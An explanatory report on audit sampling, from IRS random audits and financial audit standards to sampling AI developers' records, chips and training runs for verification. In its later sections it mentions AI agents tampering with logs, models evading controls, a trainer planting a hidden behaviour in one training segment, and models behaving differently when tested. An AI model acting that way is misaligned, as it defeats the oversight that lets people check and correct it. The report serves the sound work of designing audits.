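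The IRS makes far more ordinary audits than random ones, but the ordinary audits reflect its existing suspicions. An agency might audit 1,000 restaurants a year and find violations in 300 of them, but never audit consultants because it believes they are honest. Every violation in its files would then come from a restaurant. A formula fitted to those files could not correct the agency's belief about consultants, even if half of them cheated.

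If the agency moved 100 audits from restaurants to randomly chosen consultants, and about half of all consultants cheated, it would find about 50 violations instead of 30. If only 5% of consultants cheated, it would find about five, so it would learn how common cheating was but catch 25 fewer violations than it would have in restaurants. The agency can't know which case it is in until it has done the random audits.

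### Combining random and targeted selection

Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, asked whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure it. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A statistical model predicts, from the contents of each return, how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. The agency sorts returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It holds a lottery in which high-risk bins have a better chance, while every return keeps some chance of selection.
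4. After the audits, it weights each result by one divided by that return's chance of selection.

In the last step, a risky return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten returns, and a safe-looking one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. The agency can choose how strongly predicted risk affects the odds of selection.

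The team tested several methods using research audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew what an examiner had found on every return. In each simulated year, a method could select 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and the results became available to it a year later. All the methods began with two years of purely random selection. The table shows average results for four of the methods over 20 trials.

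| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of estimates between trials | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predictions | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

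Adaptive Bin Sampling found about 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random selection and kept the estimate almost free of bias, but its estimates varied about 1.7 times as much from trial to trial. In any one trial, the 10% mix would usually have come closer to the truth because its estimates varied so little. Henderson and colleagues still think a method without a guarantee against bias is unacceptable for many public purposes. Outside a simulation, an agency can't see how large the bias is, and a biased estimate can stay wrong in the same direction year after year.

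Their results also weaken one argument for random audits. The method that always followed its own predictions found the most tax, so the feedback problem did not cost it revenue. Its model was wrong only when the team used it to estimate the total missing tax. The two initial years of random audits probably helped, and the model's mistakes kept leading it to returns it would otherwise have ignored. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population with a larger budget.

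The IRS has since moved towards combining random and targeted selection. According to GAO, it now uses AI models to select 1,500 returns for research audits by lottery from the whole population, with subgroups that favour new or unfamiliar kinds of error. In most years it adds 2,500 returns with a high predicted tax change. The sample of 1,500 gives every return a chance of selection and is the one meant to represent taxpayers in general.

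### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Random audits can also show whether an agency's ordinary selection is fair. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from name and neighbourhood. Because these estimates are imperfect, they calculated lower and upper bounds for the difference in audit rates, and concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

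The researchers could find this disparity without random audits by comparing who was audited with who was not, but they needed random audits to explain it. One possible explanation was that Black taxpayers underreported more tax. Ordinary audits couldn't test this because they don't measure underreporting among people the IRS didn't audit. Elzayn and colleagues therefore pooled 71,878 research audits of returns from 2010 to 2014.

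Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often. The team then used the research audits to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. When they targeted excessive claims for refundable credits, which the IRS publicly describes as the focus of its main programme for these taxpayers, they selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. They selected them at a lower rate when they targeted the total amount of underreported tax.

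The difference comes from business income. The claimants who underreported the most were disproportionately not Black, and most of them had hidden enough business income to appear eligible for the credit. Audits that focused on excessive credits gave this group too little priority, because much of their unpaid tax was unrelated to the credit. Changing the target would uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more.

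This is good evidence that a small random sample can reveal a flaw in a much larger system of targeted checks. Research audits made up only about 2% of the returns the IRS audited for 2014. The agency's selection system did not use race, so nobody could have found the cause just by reading the formula's inputs.

### The case against auditing the compliant

Critics object that many random audits examine people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of randomly chosen audits found less than $200. The taxpayers involved still have to find documents and answer questions, and may pay an adviser. Some will resent the audit and may comply less in future. An agency could compensate these taxpayers, much as Border and Sobel's schemes pay rebates to people who pass an audit, but it would have to fund the payments.

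An agency that audits at random also gives up what its examiners could have found elsewhere. In the simulation, purely random selection recovered $12.7 million, while each of the alternatives recovered more than $40 million from the same number of audits. When the violation is pollution or an unsafe product, the loss falls on the people a better-chosen inspection would have protected.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) tested the value of inspectors' judgement in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned about half of 960 industrial plants to receive extra inspections, which brought them up to at least the prescribed minimum frequency. The regulator kept choosing its inspections of the other plants as before.

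The experiment more than doubled inspections at the treated plants, and the regulator cited those plants for violations more than twice as often. Yet the plants complied only slightly more with the pollution limits, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections found few extreme polluters, which were the plants the regulator was most willing to punish.

The team modeled how the regulator picks plants to inspect, in order to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The model implied that inspections chosen by the regulator led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random ones.

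This is strong evidence against replacing targeted inspections with random ones to reduce violations. It is weaker evidence against using a small random sample for measurement, which the experiment did not test. Duflo and her co-authors also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An authority that targets well despite poor information has a lot to gain from better information, and it can collect some of that with a random sample while most of its inspectors continue targeted inspections.

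The share of checks chosen at random should depend on how much the authority already knows. Gujarat's inspectors had dealt with the same kinds of plants for years. An authority in a new field has less reason to trust its suspicions and is likely to learn more from its early random checks.

### The IRS in 2026

The IRS now has fewer people for either kind of audit. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told Congress that the audit rate fell from 1% of individual returns for 2010 to 0.3% of those for 2020. Under the deterrence condition, penalties would have had to more than triple to offset that drop. Congress provided new enforcement money in 2022 but later took back 92% of it, and about a fifth of the agency's staff left in 2025.

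The IRS began about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Its division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new examinations from March to September. Examiners from that division also carry out the research audits, so the pause may have delayed those too. Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that by January 2026 the agency had 17,517 people working on audits and collection, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024.

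The research programme had already shrunk before these cuts, and the smaller samples limit what it can show. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500 under the new design. IRS officials told GAO that the overall tax gap estimate would also become less certain. According to a later GAO update, they said in May 2025 that other priorities had forced them to suspend work on a process for validating the AI models that draw the sample.

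The agency has also stopped publishing on schedule. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reports that a tax gap update for 2023, due in autumn 2025, had still not appeared by mid-November 2026. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap the agency could close. Johnson accepts that such a review may be worthwhile but argues that it shouldn't hold up the figures, which lawmakers need as a baseline for judging the staff cuts. The delay shows a weakness in relying on an agency to publish measurements of its own performance.

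### What an AI regulator could measure

An AI regulator could use the same method wherever developers hold many similar records. Internal incidents are a good candidate because developers' notices under California's SB 53 leave out incidents they judge to be below the law's threshold. A regulator with access to the internal logs could sample events at random, including those the developer had dismissed.

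Suppose the frontier developers together logged 20,000 internal events in a year without reporting them, and their staff had marked 1,000 as serious and 19,000 as minor. The regulator draws 200 at random from each group and decides that the developers should have reported ten of the serious events and one of the minor ones. Each serious event in the sample stands for five and each minor one for 95, so the regulator estimates that the developers should have reported 50 + 95 = 145 of the events. The regulator could also draw a separate random sample for each developer to compare developers, or use the results to improve how it picks events for closer investigation.

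The example also shows that the method estimates rare violations poorly. Most of the estimate comes from a single minor event. With one violation found in a sample of 200, the true number among the 19,000 minor events could plausibly be from a handful to about 500. A larger sample would narrow this range, but no practical sample would give a useful estimate of something that happens once in a million records, even though one such event could matter more than all the others.

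The regulator would also share some limits with tax agencies. It could not measure events that were never logged, and it could not tell from the error rate alone whether a developer had hidden an event or misjudged it. Unlike tax agencies, it would usually lack a clear legal standard to check reports against, since two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a test materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

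Speed would matter more in AI audits than it does in tax audits. The IRS took six years to turn its audits of 2014–2016 returns into an estimate, but many AI developers replace their leading models within months. A regulator would have to finish its checks while the models were still in use.

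## The case for sampling records inside one firm: financial audit standards

Financial audits avoid the problem of sampling from a small population of firms, because every company listed on an American stock exchange has to file audited accounts each year. Auditors instead sample records within each company, from its invoices, payments and approvals.

In the United States, auditors of public companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that also inspects audit firms. Auditors of most other American organizations follow *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling*, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Many other countries use a version of International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530. The Irish and British audit regulators publish theirs as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling*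 (2022) and FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). AS 2315, AU-C 530 and ISA 530 have much the same requirements.

### From a list of records to a conclusion

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and an auditor wants to know how often managers did so last year. The auditor first defines the population, in this case all the payments made that year, and checks that the list of them is complete. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of US federal agencies, warns against picking records out of file drawers unless the auditor has established that the drawers contain all the records.

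The right list to sample depends on the fault the auditor is looking for. An auditor who samples recorded sales and looks for the matching shipments can find invented sales, but not shipments that the company failed to record as sales. To find those, the auditor has to sample the shipping log and trace each sampled shipment to the accounts. For bills left out of the accounts, the PCAOB suggests sampling the payments the company made afterwards.

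The auditor then decides how much error to tolerate. For approvals, the limit is called the tolerable rate. The PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the approval procedure, and 10% or more when other tests also provide evidence. For amounts of money, the limit is called the tolerable misstatement, the largest total dollar error the auditor will accept in the balance.

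Every item on the list must have a chance of selection. The auditor can use random numbers, or take every fiftieth item after a random start, provided the list has no pattern that repeats at the same interval. The standards also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying not to favour some over others. They discourage taking a block of adjacent items, such as one week's payments, because nearby items tend to be similar.

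If the company has lost the document the auditor needs to test a selected item, IAASA requires the auditor to count that item as faulty unless another procedure can test it. Without this rule, a company could improve its result by losing its worst files.

Finally, the auditor projects the errors in the sample to the whole population. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor examines every twentieth item on a list of 1,000 and finds that the 50 sampled items are overstated by $3,000 in total. The projected overstatement for the whole list is 20 times that, or $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the balance would fail even though the auditor found only $3,000 of errors.

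A company in this position may argue that the error was a one-off. ISA 530 lets auditors leave such an anomaly out of the projection only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after extra work to show that it does not affect other items. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large audit firms and found that practice varied. One firm prohibited its auditors from treating errors as anomalies, while another reported that its auditors did so in somewhat less than half of cases and didn't need to consult anyone outside the audit team.

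### Why 59 clean records are enough

Suppose a share r of a company's records is faulty. A randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − r, so n randomly chosen records are all sound with probability (1 − r)^n. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely when the fault rate is at the tolerable limit. If b is the risk the auditor will accept of being fooled in this way, the sample size is

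n = ln(b) / ln(1 − r),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With b and r both at 0.05, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. If 59 random records turn out to be sound, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty. This means that if 5% or more were faulty, a sample of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

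The table shows how many records the auditor needs, with no faults among them, for other limits and levels of confidence.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The PCAOB gives 60 items without a fault as an acceptable result when the tolerable fault rate is 5%. GAO sets a minimum of 45 items for tests of a procedure such as payment approval. The settings that Christensen and colleagues collected from audit firms imply samples of 22 to 59 items.

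At 95% confidence, the highest fault rate consistent with a clean sample of n records is about 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for samples of more than 30, because some surgeons were claiming that a new technique had caused no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. Similarly, an auditor who wants to show that fewer than one record in 1,000 is faulty needs about 3,000 clean records.

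### When one record is faulty

An auditor who finds one fault in a sample of 59 can no longer conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all records are faulty. If 5% were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no more than one fault about 20% of the time, so an auditor who accepted the result would be taking a 20% risk of error instead of 5%. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 7.8%. To tolerate one fault and still show that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would have had to plan for 93 records, or 124 to tolerate two faults.

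The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who tests 60 items against a 5% limit may conclude that the risk is too high after finding two or more faults. It leaves the case of exactly one fault to the auditor's judgement.

Two of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues let their auditors double the sample after finding a fault and accept the result if no more appear. With a first sample of 59 records and a true fault rate of 5%, this raises the risk of accepting the result from 4.8% to about 5.6%. The first 59 records contain exactly one fault 15.1% of the time, and the next 59 are clean in 4.8% of those cases, which adds 0.7 percentage points to the risk. The risk would keep growing if the auditor extended the sample again each time another fault appeared. An expert at another firm said its auditors typically don't extend samples, because they would probably keep finding faults.

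Small samples can also be unfair to companies with good records. If only 1% of a company's records are faulty, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Auditors worry less about rejecting good records than about accepting bad ones, since further testing would normally correct the mistake, though the company and the auditor still pay for that testing.

### Why a larger file hardly needs a larger sample

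The sample size formula doesn't include the number of records. If 5% of the records in a file are faulty, each draw has a 5% chance of picking a faulty one, whether the file holds ten thousand records or ten million. File size matters only when the sample is a noticeable share of the file, because each sound record the auditor removes raises the proportion of faulty records among the rest.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of records are faulty, an auditor needs a sample of 59 records, all clean, whether the file holds 10,000 records or a million. The sample falls to 57 for a file of 1,000 and 45 for a file of 100. In a file of 20, one faulty record is already 5%, so the auditor has to examine 19. IAASA warns that sampling is often less efficient than other ways of gathering evidence when the population is small.

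### Drawing dollars instead of invoices

If an auditor draws invoices at random, a $50 invoice is as likely to be selected as a $500,000 one, although an error in the larger invoice could distort the accounts far more. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor instead draws individual dollars at random and examines the whole invoice containing each one, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected.

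Suppose a company's customers owe it $10 million, according to its accounts, and the auditor will tolerate an error of $500,000. That is 5% of the balance. For 95% confidence, the auditor multiplies the balance by a factor of 3.0, the same 3 as in the rule of three, and divides by the tolerable error:

n = $10,000,000 × 3.0 / $500,000 = 60.

To make the 60 selections, the auditor lists the invoices with a running total, chooses a random dollar among the first $166,667, and selects the invoices containing that dollar and every 166,667th dollar after it. An invoice for $166,667 or more is always selected, because it is at least as large as the interval between selected dollars. An invoice for $50,000 has a 30% chance of selection, and one for $500 has a 0.3% chance.

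If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the accounts overstate the balance by less than $500,000. Suppose instead that the auditor finds an invoice recorded at $20,000 that should have been $15,000. It is overstated by 25%, and since it stands for $166,667 of the balance, the projected error is a quarter of that, or about $41,700. The usual method then raises the upper limit on the total error to roughly $570,000, which is more than the auditor can tolerate.

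The method is much weaker when companies understate amounts. If a company records a $90,000 debt as $900, the debt's chance of selection falls from 54% to 0.54%, and a debt recorded as zero has no chance. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, recommends the method for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements and no items of zero value. Companies usually want to overstate what customers owe them, so the method suits audits of those debts. An AI developer would more often want to understate an incident's severity, and an auditor who sampled by recorded severity would tend to miss the understated incidents.

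### Examining the largest items in full

Auditors often examine all of the most important items instead of sampling them. The AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) gives the example of a company that has bought $2 million of new equipment and buildings. Five large purchases for a plant expansion account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the other $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large purchases, then decide whether to sample the small ones.

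An error in any one of the large purchases could make the accounts misleading, so the auditor gains little from selecting them at random. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they could not justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed required or encouraged their auditors to do this.

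The auditor may also pick items that look risky for other reasons, such as a debt owed by a customer in financial trouble. But results for items chosen this way apply only to those items. If all five large purchases in the AICPA example are correct, the auditor has checked 80% of the money but still has no sample evidence about the 400 small purchases. Whether those purchases need testing depends on how much error they could contain and what other evidence the auditor has.

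Software can sometimes make sampling unnecessary, for instance by comparing every invoice with every shipment. The AICPA does not count such a comparison as sampling because the auditor isn't inferring anything about unexamined records. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026), which issues the international standards, proposed changes to three related standards, partly to take account of new technology, but it did not propose changes to ISA 530.

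### What the standards leave to judgement

The standards don't require a particular sample size or a random draw. All three accept non-statistical sampling, in which the auditor may choose items haphazardly or decide by judgement what the results mean. The auditor is still supposed to use a sample about as large as a statistical one would have been. Without a random draw, though, the auditor can't calculate the chance of being misled. GAO tells auditors of federal agencies that they should generally use statistical methods when they need a sample.

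In the 2015 survey, three of the six firms used statistical methods to test company procedures. Five permitted haphazard selection for these tests, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to draw a random sample in a spreadsheet, and that some evidence suggests auditors struggle to avoid bias when they choose items themselves.

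Auditors also choose the level of confidence. For tests of amounts, one of the surveyed firms would accept a confidence level as low as 30% from the sample alone, and the lowest levels at the other five ranged from 33% to 63%. The firm that would go down to 30% does so only when other evidence already suggests a low risk of error. The PCAOB sets out the reasoning as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling-test risk.

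Audit risk is the chance that a serious error remains in the accounts after the audit. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's own procedures fail to stop it. Analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's tests other than sampling, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's, miss the error. The last risk is the chance that the sample misses it too.

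Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, assumes that a serious error will certainly arise, and thinks the company's procedures would miss it half the time and the other audit tests would miss it 30% of the time. The sample can then have a 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, risk of missing the error. For the $10 million balance, the factor of 3.0 falls to about 1.1, and the auditor needs 22 selections instead of 60.

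The saving is justified only if the estimates behind it are accurate. If the company's procedures are useless, the actual audit risk in this example is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. Financial auditors can base their estimates on long experience with similar companies, but the first auditors of AI safety records would have little such experience and would need larger samples.

### Looking at the right record and missing the fault

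The calculations so far cover only sampling risk, the chance that an unlucky draw misrepresents the whole population. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing more items and eliminate it by examining all of them.

Non-sampling risk covers all the other ways an auditor can reach a wrong conclusion. The auditor may choose a test that can't reveal the fault, such as asking customers to confirm the debts in the accounts when the problem is debts the company never recorded. Or the auditor may examine a faulty document and miss the fault. Either mistake could happen even if the auditor examined every record.

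The formula for 59 records assumes that the auditor recognizes every faulty record, so the detection probability, d, is 1. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, a file with 5% faulty records looks like one with 2.5%. The chance that all 59 records appear sound then rises from 5% to 22%, and the auditor needs 119 records to bring it back below 5%. If the auditor cannot recognize the fault at all, no sample is large enough to detect it.

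The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, and its risk formula assumes that auditors have achieved this. That assumption may be reasonable when the auditor is checking for a missing signature, which any trained person can spot, but it is less convincing when the auditor has to judge whether an estimate is sound or an explanation is honest.

### Why samples are weak against concealed fraud

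A sample of 59 works well for routine errors, which careless staff scatter through a file, but a deliberate falsehood may involve only one record. In the earlier railway example, a sample of 59 from the 50,000 brake safety records has about a one in 850 chance of including a single forged record. The auditor would have to examine 47,500 records to have a 95% chance of drawing the forged one.

A sample is more likely to include part of a larger fraud, but the auditor may still not recognize it. Suppose an employee at the company with the $10 million balance creates 100 false invoices for $4,000 each, all far below the size that auditors examine individually. They make up 4% of the balance, so 60 selections have a 91% chance of including at least one. But if the employee has also forged the supporting documents and the auditor sees through one forgery in ten, the chance of discovering the fraud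 falls to 21%.

People who commit fraud can also keep the evidence off the list the auditor samples from. The main protection is the test for completeness, which works best when the auditor can compare the list with a source the wrongdoer doesn't control, such as a bank or a customer.

Under the standards, an auditor who finds a falsified record in a sample should do more than recalculate the fault rate. The PCAOB notes that fraud normally calls for a wider inquiry than an error does, and under ISA 530 the auditor may examine every item that shares a feature with the faulty ones, such as location or period. One forged approval in a sample of 60 might fall within a tolerable rate of 5%, but it would give the auditor reason to doubt the forger's other documents.

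## Sampling an AI developer's records

AI developers hold large numbers of similar records, though no single ledger covers safety. An auditor could sample many of these records much as financial auditors sample invoices. The auditor first has to decide which claim the sample should test, because the claim determines what to draw and from which list.

### What an auditor could draw

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the records an auditor would need at each stage of a model's life and suggests a test for each. For example, an auditor could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested for safety, or check whether confirmed misuse led to a change in safeguards. The table applies this approach to six possible sampling units.

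| Sampling unit | Claim it could test | Who holds the list | How an omission might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test run | The published score includes every run of the test | Developer's testing team | Computer job records show runs missing from the list |
| Model transcript (a record of what a model wrote and did) | The model tried to evade its controls in fewer than 1% of sessions | Developer | Billing records show more sessions than the list |
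| Incident ticket | The company notified officials of every serious incident | Developer's safety team | Alerts, staff messages or outside complaints have no matching ticket |
| Access log entry | Only approved staff opened the model weights | Developer's security team or its cloud provider | Login or network records show access with no matching entry |
| Training segment | The company trained the model on the data it declared | Developer's training team | One segment's end doesn't match the next one's start |
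| Chip | The company carried out no undeclared large training run | A public registry, if governments create one | Inspectors find a chip that isn't in the registry |

In every row but the last, the list comes from the developer or a company it pays. Some logs link each entry to the one before, so that nobody can delete or change an entry unnoticed. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in such a chain. It proposes routing every external action of an AI system through a checkpoint that records the action before carrying it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, the highest of which calls for tamper-evident logs across a developer's infrastructure.

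The company under audit may also decide which period the list covers. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. That choice may have been reasonable, but a sample from those weeks can't support a conclusion about May. AI models can also interfere with records. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents in that incident tried to tamper with logs.

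### Inspecting chips for traces of training

A developer's files are least useful for checking whether it has trained a model in secret, since they would leave out the secret run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling the chips instead. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced, specialized chips, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make them. Governments could therefore track each chip from the factory and keep a directory of owners, which would give inspectors a list to sample from that the developer didn't write.

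In Shavit's design, software built into each chip saves snapshots at random moments of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also stores a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. An inspector draws chips from the directory, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply the record of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector repeats parts of the training to test whether the record is genuine, then checks whether the run broke any rule.

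The number of chips to inspect comes from the auditor's formula for a clean sample, n = ln(b) / ln(1 − r). Here b is the accepted risk of missing a forbidden run, and r is the share of the company's chips that hold evidence of one:

r = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−v × m)).

The terms, with values from one of Shavit's cases, are as follows:

- H is the number of arithmetic operations in the forbidden part of the run, here 9.9 × 10^24.
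- a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, about 8.6 × 10^19 for an Nvidia H100.
- T is the length of the run, 365 days. Dividing H by a and T gives 314 chips, the fewest that could finish in time.
- C is the number of chips the company owns, 100,000, so 0.314% of them took part.
- v is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, 0.1, and m is the number of days between inspections, 30. The last bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in that time, 95%.

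Multiplying 0.314% by 95% gives r = 0.298%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, b is 0.1 and the formula gives 771 chips over the year, or about 64 a month. Snapshots from before the run reached the legal limit would show only a permitted model, so H counts only the operations after that point. The 90% chance therefore applies to runs at least twice the limit.

Training more slowly on fewer chips does little to help a company avoid detection, because the run then lasts through more inspections. Shavit calculates that it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Buying more chips for other work helps the company more. The total number of chips matters here, unlike the size of a payment file, because a given training run uses the same number of chips however many the company owns. A company with 10 million chips would need about 77,200 inspections a year instead of 771. Larger runs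 are easier to find. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, a little above the threshold in California's SB 53, inspectors would need to check only 60 of 100,000 chips a year.

Shavit left several problems open. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and inspectors have no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Researchers also had no proven method for detecting a well-forged training record.

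*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling but relies less on what a chip logs about itself. It describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, only one of which uses security features on the chip. Network taps and sensors such as power meters could work with existing chips, and whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could reveal what the equipment misses. Many of the devices still need development and testing against people determined to cheat.

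Inspectors would check the work a company declares by re-running random parts of it. To look for undeclared work, they would use compute accounting, which compares the total computing the chips did with the amount the declared work explains. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the company's key argument would be that too little unverified computing remains for a violation, so it would pass only if its own figures showed this.

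The accounting is difficult because a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, so its hours of operation reveal little about how much work it did. Power readings help, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place. Re-running a sample of the work can confirm this. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), inspectors can put a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden if they can repeat declared work.

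Random sampling is poor at detecting a forgery in which a company joins pieces of several real training runs and presents them as one. Each piece would pass a re-run, and only the few joins would be false. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that need little compute on every segment, as well as compute-intensive tests on a few.

### Re-running pieces of a training run

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a spot-check of this kind and tested it on small models. An inspector can repeat a short stretch of training almost exactly by starting from the same saved state and using the same data. Retraining the whole model and comparing the results wouldn't work, because two runs from different starting points end with different weights even if the developer is honest.

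In one scheme, the trainer divides a training run into segments of 50 steps and saves the model's state at both ends of each. The trainer then publishes a hash of the saved states, which makes later changes to them detectable. A lottery picks the segments to check only after the hash is published. The inspector restores the starting state of each chosen segment, repeats its 50 steps and measures how far the result is from the claimed end state.

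If a trainer has fabricated 10% of the segments, each draw has a 90% chance of missing them. The chance that 29 draws all miss is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so 29 draws catch at least 95% of such runs. Ten draws catch about 65%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the same figure for customers who check ten of 1,000 blocks of work by an AI provider.

Nguyen and colleagues used ten draws in their experiments. They trained three types of model and tested 45 fabricated runs of each type at each level of fabrication.

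| Share of run fabricated | Highest share that should pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result was for an image classifier, where 22 of the 45 runs with 10% fabrication passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws hit a fabricated segment. This was expected in about 30% of runs but happened in 47%, which seems to have been bad luck. In the remaining run, the inspector drew a partly false segment. The trainer had stopped after 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the result was close enough to pass. The tolerance was loose because graphics chips don't repeat this model's calculations exactly. More draws would make the sampling failures less common, but an inspector who drew the partly false segment could still accept it.

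The spot-check caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with all the steps. The full method, which also included statistical tests, wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier and no honest runs of the other two types. Statistical tests of the trainer's own figures barely distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones. They ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

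These results are stronger evidence that the arithmetic of spot-checks works than that inspectors could use spot-checks on a frontier model. The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and the forgers used one simple method without adapting it to the check. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mainly because the inspector first trained a reference model.

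A trainer who tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, would also have a good chance of escaping detection. Ten draws would include that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. If the inspector reveals the draws during training, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest of the run.

### When one failure in 100,000 is too many

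Financial auditors can often tolerate a fault rate of 5%. An AI model that helped with a biological weapon in 5% of the conversations where someone asked would be unacceptable, because even one success might be a disaster. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000, an auditor has to check about 300,000 items and find no faults to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. At ten minutes an item, that would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work.

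The required sample grows if the auditor wants to rule out several kinds of failure at once. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted risk of error among the claims. With ten claims, each is allowed a 0.5% risk of error instead of 5%, which raises the sample to about 530,000 items. Even if the auditor finds no failures in the sample, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could have a failure rate just below 1 in 100,000 and still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

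The sampled items must also come from the activity the claim describes. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, warns that adding more test transcripts only makes the estimate for that test more precise. To extend the result to real users, an auditor needs a separate argument that the test resembles real use, which is harder to make because models may behave differently when tested.

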